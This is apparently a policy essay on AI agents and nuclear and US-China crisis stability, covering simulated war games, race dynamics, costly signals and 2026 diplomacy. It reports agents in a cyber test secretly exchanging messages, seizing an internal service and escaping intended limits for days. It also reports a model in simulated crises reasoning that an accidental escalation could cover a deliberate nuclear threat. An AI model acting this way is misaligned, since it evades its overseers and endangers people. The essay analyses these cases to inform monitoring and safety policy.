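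7. A's ministry finds the agent's records two days later and offers them to B. But B knows that agents can fake records, and that A could have written these itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the radar failed B saw a 10% chance that A was preparing to strike. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A would disable a radar like this if it were preparing to strike, and a 1% chance that an accident would do so if it were not. The failure would then raise B's estimate that A is preparing to strike to about 77%. If B put the chance of an accident at 5%, its estimate would rise only to 40%. Publicity about incidents like those in 2026 could therefore make leaders slower to assume the worst, although a state that really was attacking could also blame a runaway agent.

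The crisis could stop at almost any step. A might find the agent's records within an hour, as AISI nearly did. B might decide to wait, trusting its submarines to survive. States have tolerated many network intrusions without going to war, and most accidents would hit something less sensitive than a warning radar. The danger is greatest where agents, nuclear warning systems and an existing crisis come together, so governments could reduce it a good deal by keeping agents away from anything connected with a rival's nuclear forces.

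A state could also mistake a real attack for an accident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. If its own agents had caused several false alarms, staff might dismiss the signs of a real attack as another false alarm.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments might also use agents to interpret a crisis and recommend what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three models would act as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear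 war.

Payne also built in accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of moving one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them, but in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

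Behaviour also depended heavily on deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games with no deadline and in every game that had one. A ministry that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge what the adviser would recommend in a crisis.

The games are much weaker evidence about how a real crisis would go. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory. In some scenarios, the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. No people played under the same rules, so the results can't show that people would have been more careful. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

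Payne recounts that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare language models with national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In the same year, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Together with Payne's games, they are a good reason to test any model before it advises a government, but they are weak evidence that it would cause a war.

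### The third risk of an AI race

In past arms races, a state could fall behind its rival or provoke a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build AI more capable than humans adds a third risk, that a state could win and then lose control of what it had built. They reason that building such AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A state that puts enormous value on finishing first will have less time for safety research and spend less on it. It will also keep more secrets, making it harder for outsiders to spot problems and for rivals to work together on them. Even a cautious government may cut corners if it thinks finishing second means subjugation.

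A race also gives great influence to whoever is least cautious. If five governments judge an AI system too dangerous to build and a sixth disagrees, the sixth may build it. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wants the United States to build a lead large enough that it can use part of it for safety. A country 12 months ahead could spend eight months on safety and still finish first, but a country six months ahead could not, and estimates of China's lag from 2022 to 2025 were nearer six months. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice.

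Their own argument has gaps too. It depends on AI becoming far more capable than people and developing goals that conflict with human goals, and they accept that neither is certain. They also doubt that China is racing now, so the third risk may come more from American fears of a race than from an actual one.

Deploying agents for defence is a smaller step than racing to superintelligence. A ministry that buys an existing model to repair its software doesn't make anyone's research less careful. But governments that fear attack will want the best agents as soon as possible, and their money and impatience could push developers to release models with less testing. OpenAI's agents in July were nowhere near superintelligent, and OpenAI could contain them once it knew what they were doing, but they carried on for days before it realised. The incident is a warning about monitoring more than about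 agents too capable to stop.

### Keeping agents within limits

Supporters of deployment can reply that a well-run ministry would never give an agent the freedom these agents had. The ministry could limit an agent's permissions, for example by letting it read logs but not change them, or reach the ministry's own network but not the internet. This reduces the harm from all three kinds of failure, but only as long as the barrier holds, and OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents off the internet. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that security controls must be independent of one another, so that an agent that defeats one still faces the rest. Records of what an agent does should also be beyond its reach.

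**Human approval** is practical if people review only the actions that matter. If every action needed approval, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a year would send its supervisors about 270 requests a day, and they would soon stop reading them carefully. If only 1% needed approval, there would be about three a day. This protects well against errors and somewhat against manipulation, but not against an agent that finds a way to act without asking.

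*Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends matching the level of approval to the risk. For military decision support, cyber operations and systems close to nuclear forces, it also recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system.

Narrow tasks make it easier to notice when an agent strays, but they don't stop it from straying. Each ExploitGym task was narrow, and agents began to stray when they could not complete theirs. A ministry should therefore also test what an agent does with an impossible task, and reward it for reporting that it is stuck.

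The strongest reply is that not deploying agents may be riskier. Suppose agents would prevent four serious intrusions a year, each costing £10 million, but bring a 5% annual chance of a serious accident. On average, a government would gain from deploying them if the accident would cost less than £800 million. A tax office might well accept those odds. The same calculation fails for a nuclear warning system, where an accident could contribute to a war, so the reply is convincing for many civilian networks but not for all the networks a government wants to protect.

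### Whether known failures would stop a frightened government

OpenAI's conduct before the July attack is some evidence of how organisations react to warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline on 5 July, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had a new way to exchange messages.

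OpenAI's staff stopped, made repairs and carried on, as engineers usually do after a fault. This was not reckless, but the managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. AISI ended its test at once, but a test is easy to end because nobody depends on it.

AI companies talked about slowing down in general. Employees of leading AI companies published a letter in July, and in September Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The article in War on the Rocks warns that this could be "performative restraint", in which companies announce limits but keep the power to decide what the limits mean. It cites a 2023 open letter in which thousands of people demanded a pause that never came. But it credits OpenAI with disclosing the July attack and letting outsiders investigate.

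This is only partial evidence about governments. AI companies face commercial pressure to continue, while a government may be under attack, which is a stronger reason to keep its agents running. But ministers answer to voters, and Australia's ministers moved towards regulation after the Medicare intrusion. After an accident, a government that felt safe might well suspend its agents for months, while one that felt threatened would be more likely to fix the known fault within days, as OpenAI did in early July.

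Pausing agents also becomes harder the longer a government uses them. A ministry that has laid off its analysts can't switch the agents off without leaving its network unwatched, which would be most dangerous during a crisis with a rival.

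## Whether a leading state can reassure its rivals

Governments could hold unreliable agents back more easily if they feared one another less. A state that leads in AI could try to reduce that fear by promising not to use its lead to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and ask how the United States could make the promise believable. They present restraint as a benefit to Americans rather than a concession, because a war with a major power would do the country extreme harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war by designing its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable.

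### Why rivals would doubt the promise

Any promise a leading state makes to reassure its rivals runs into the commitment problem, because nobody can force a dominant state to keep its word. Patell and Guest describe two ways powerful AI makes this problem worse.

One obstacle to reassurance has been called the power shift problem. If a leading state promises not to dominate its rivals, the penalty for breaking that promise may look large today but be tiny compared with what the state could gain from domination. If the penalty is 20 and domination is worth 100, the state will break its promise. Raising the penalty to 120 may not help, because AI could make the state so rich that it hardly notices the loss, or so strong that nobody can enforce the penalty.

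The other is the type shift problem: a state's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when domination comes within reach. If each new administration has a 90% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that four in a row will do so is about 66%.

### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one, so promises alone prove little. A costly signal is an action requiring a sacrifice that either gives the rival evidence of the state's intentions or changes what the state will later want to do. Patell and Guest model the problem in three stages. The leading state first sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

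A state **ties its hands** when it arranges to pay a penalty only if it breaks its word. An American president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. If an aggressive government would gain V from domination and lose m by breaking its word, it keeps the promise only when

m ≥ V

If the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, both peaceful and aggressive governments will make it and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which kind of government it faces. Damage to a government's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant United States would depend less on other countries' trust. Patell and Guest think the threat of such damage would make the promise somewhat more credible, but probably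 not enough by itself.

**Sunk costs** are costs that a state pays at once, whatever it does later. The standard example from military crises is mobilising troops, which shows that a government is serious about fighting. To show restraint, a government could pay for research into making AI systems obey limits. Suppose it spends 20 on this research to avoid a war that would cost it 50. A peaceful government would pay, but so would an aggressive one that also hopes to gain 100 from domination later. Once the aggressive government has the advantage, it has already spent the 20, so that spending gives it no reason to hold back.

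**Instalment costs** also fall due whatever the state does, but later, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's country. They fail to reassure rivals for the same reason.

**Reducible costs** are costs that a state pays in advance and can partly recover, depending on how it behaves. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die, so the shelters suggest that it is willing to fight. To signal restraint, a government needs an expense that it recovers by keeping the peace. It could leave assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. Such a deposit works even if voters don't care about its promise not to attack, but the deposit must be worth more to the state than domination, and the state must be unable to take it back by force.

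### Guarantees that rule domination out

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are actions taken now that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals later. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the ability to design a weapon that could disarm a rival, or that refuse to design one no matter who asks. A rival that was sure of this would have less reason to fear the American lead.

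No state can yet guarantee to its rivals that its AI models won't help develop weapons. Developers can't make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model file can cheaply train the refusals away. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about were harmless and that the United States had no hidden ones. Even a model that never worked on weapons could produce science that weapons designers use, and it might help build a successor without the same limits.

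Developers could try to make the limits pass from each model to the next. But locking a model's principles in place would make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

### What could start now and what could not

The United States could begin some measures to reassure its rivals with existing tools. It could hold regular talks with them, which would at least give them new evidence of its intentions as its leaders changed. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and let more members of Congress see the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

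Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the effect would depend heavily on the wording. One earlier bill covered combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. It might not cover an attack by AI systems that lasted an hour and involved no soldiers. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Changing such rules could also backfire if rivals took it as a sign that the United States had a new weapon to regulate.

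Other measures would need inventions or political changes that seem unlikely. One is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Most of the technology exists, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing.

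Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner would be tempted to fool the sensors into reporting an attack, and an enemy would want to make the sensors miss a real one. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a rival's airspace, which requires only the missile's location.

Automatic penalties would lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare them to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a mechanism that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. European governments triggered the snapback in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. An automatic penalty for a first strike would therefore have to work without anyone's cooperation.

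| Measure | What it needs first | Effect on the temptation to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Nothing new | Eases it slightly |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Developers' consent, and models that obey more reliably | Eases it slightly |
| More control by Congress | New laws | Eases it slightly, or more if the laws cover covert action |
| AI chips held abroad | A host that both sides trust | Could ease it for as long as losing the chips would hurt |
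| Chips that block dangerous AI abilities | Perhaps several years of development | Could ease it greatly if rivals can check the chips |
| Active shields | Sensors that neither side can fool | Could ease it greatly if most weapons have them |
| Automatic penalties | A trigger that nobody can fake | Could ease it greatly, but a false alarm could be disastrous |

The estimates of these measures' effects are rough judgments. None of the measures would do much to reduce the pressure to deploy agents for defence. Even if China fully believed that the United States would never try to dominate it, Chinese ministries would still have to defend against criminals and foreign spies.

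### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think that a rival may not need complete reassurance, because it may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, near or likely to be used against it. A rival that expects to catch up needs the leading state's promise to last only until it does.

In the nuclear example used earlier for preventive war, a state did better to attack if it put the probability of subjugation above about 83%. Suppose a rival is 95% sure of each of the three propositions, given that the ones before it are true. The combined probability is about 86%, so it attacks. If the leading state's restraint lowers only the rival's confidence in the third proposition, to 85%, the combined probability falls to about 77% and the rival does better to wait. A modest signal can therefore prevent a war if the rival is close to its threshold, but a rival that would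 attack at a much lower probability would need far more reassurance.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. An American promise to use it peacefully, for example, would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to rely on the threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

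Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a rival that is certain of an American advantage and expects the worst, and Patell and Guest concede that reassuring such a rival would be very hard. But a government can partly trust another. Expert-level agents also threaten a rival's survival much less than superintelligence would, so the rival could tolerate more doubt about American intentions.

### Sharing defensive systems

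A leading state could also give its rivals some of the protection that its lead provides. At a minimum, it could share fixes for software flaws. When American companies publish patches for widely used software, Chinese users can install them too. This is more convincing than a speech because American spies can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed. But a rival can't see which flaws the American government has kept secret.

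Sharing patches and warnings can reduce the pressure to deploy. In the deploy-or-wait game, a state does better to deploy if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is more than one in three. That threshold assumes a state gets a payoff of 0 if it waits while its rival deploys. If sharing raised that payoff to 1.5, the threshold would rise to two in three. At a payoff of 2, the state would never do better by deploying.

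Sharing the agents themselves gives away much more. An agent that can find flaws in the recipient's software can also find them in the donor's, and a recipient that has the model file can remove its safeguards. The recipient could also study the agent to learn how the donor's networks respond to attack. The donor could keep the model on its own computers and let other states use it remotely, but then the recipient would have to reveal its weaknesses to a foreign supplier. It could also lose access, as foreign users of Mythos and Fable did in June. Allies might accept these terms, but China almost certainly would not. Sharing agents also spreads their deployment, even though it makes each recipient less afraid of being left behind.

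Sharing information about missile launches is a better way to ease the temptation to strike first. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange this data, so that neither would mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. The centre, which never opened, would also have revealed something about what each side's sensors could see.

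Rivals may also refuse to believe an offer to share. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, President Reagan offered to share the missile defences he hoped to build, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. President Trump, by contrast, has made clear that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

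### Agreed limits and inspection

A leading state's promises and gifts to its rivals don't remove its lead. An agreement to limit AI development would stop the lead from growing, so rivals would have less to fear even if they didn't trust the leader's intentions. Such an agreement would also reduce the danger of losing control of an AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the stag hunt. Each state prefers mutual restraint to racing, and races only because it expects the other to. Inspection could give each state confidence that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. They say inspection has succeeded under those conditions before.

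This claim is doubtful for the AI industry of 2026, where the companies closest to superintelligence train their research models and their commercial products with the same kinds of chips. It is clearly wrong for expert-level agents, which businesses already want for ordinary work. A treaty could more easily limit very large training runs than the use of agents.

Two treaties show how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a technology closely tied to civilian research but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants, and both countries destroyed the missiles they had agreed to give up. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United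 States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. AI is more like biology than missiles for an inspector, because the forbidden work resembles the permitted work.

How often inspectors visit would also matter. If a forbidden training run takes six months and inspectors visit a random 10% of declared data centres each month, they have a 47% chance of visiting the one running it before it finishes. If they visit 30%, the chance rises to 88%. They would still have to recognise the training run, and they would never visit a data centre that the state had not declared. More visits would expose more commercial secrets, and companies would resist them.

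Hendrycks and Khoja suggest using chips that report their location and AI that helps inspect data centres. They add that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect violations and stop them. This condition is fair, but it means an agreement could itself lead to an attack if one side thought it had caught the other cheating.

Verifiable limits would probably reduce the temptation to attack more than any other measure discussed here. They would only slightly reduce the pressure to deploy, because criminals would keep the models they already have. But slower progress would give defenders more time to fix flaws before attackers got better agents.

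### Proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

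Resident evaluators might catch dangerous behaviour earlier, but they would reassure China only if it believed their reports. Coordination among American companies could do more, since a smaller American lead gives rivals less reason to attack. But a smaller lead would also make American officials more afraid of falling behind, which is why the third step matters. None of the steps would take agents away from today's attackers, so the pressure to deploy would stay much the same unless the slowdown lasted.

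The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not limit what the companies may build or how the government may use their systems, so it does not reduce the temptation to attack or the pressure to deploy. If the controls worked, they could reduce the chance that a runaway agent would start a crisis.

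Calls to go further have continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people would struggle to control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" but also says the technology needs watching.

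### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that where China wrote "AI", the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

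Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

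The channel could help in a crisis like the earlier one, in which an agent accidentally disabled a warning radar and the victim thought there was a 77% chance that its rival was preparing to strike. Suppose the rival reports the accident at once, and the victim thinks a peaceful state would do this 80% of the time, while an aggressor would do it as a trick 20% of the time. The victim's estimate of the chance that its rival is preparing to strike then falls to about 45%. But a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents.

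The channel therefore reduces the temptation to strike pre-emptively, at least after accidents that someone notices quickly, but it does not reduce the temptation to attack preventively or the pressure to deploy.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help both countries notice unreliable agents, and might also make governments more willing to deploy the agents that passed.

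Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second, narrower version would not cover an agent that quietly enters a rival's network, which neither government is likely to call a major operation. If both states kept to the agreement,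 it would lower the risk of an automatic attack in a crisis. But it would not discourage a planned preventive attack, which human leaders would order anyway, and it does not limit how many defensive agents either state can deploy.

On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). The declaration does not restrict any weapon, so it reassures each leader only as far as he believes the other two.

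American policy outside the talks gives China reasons to doubt that the United States would hold back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions may protect the American lead, but they make it harder for China to believe that the lead will be temporary. After the summit Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".
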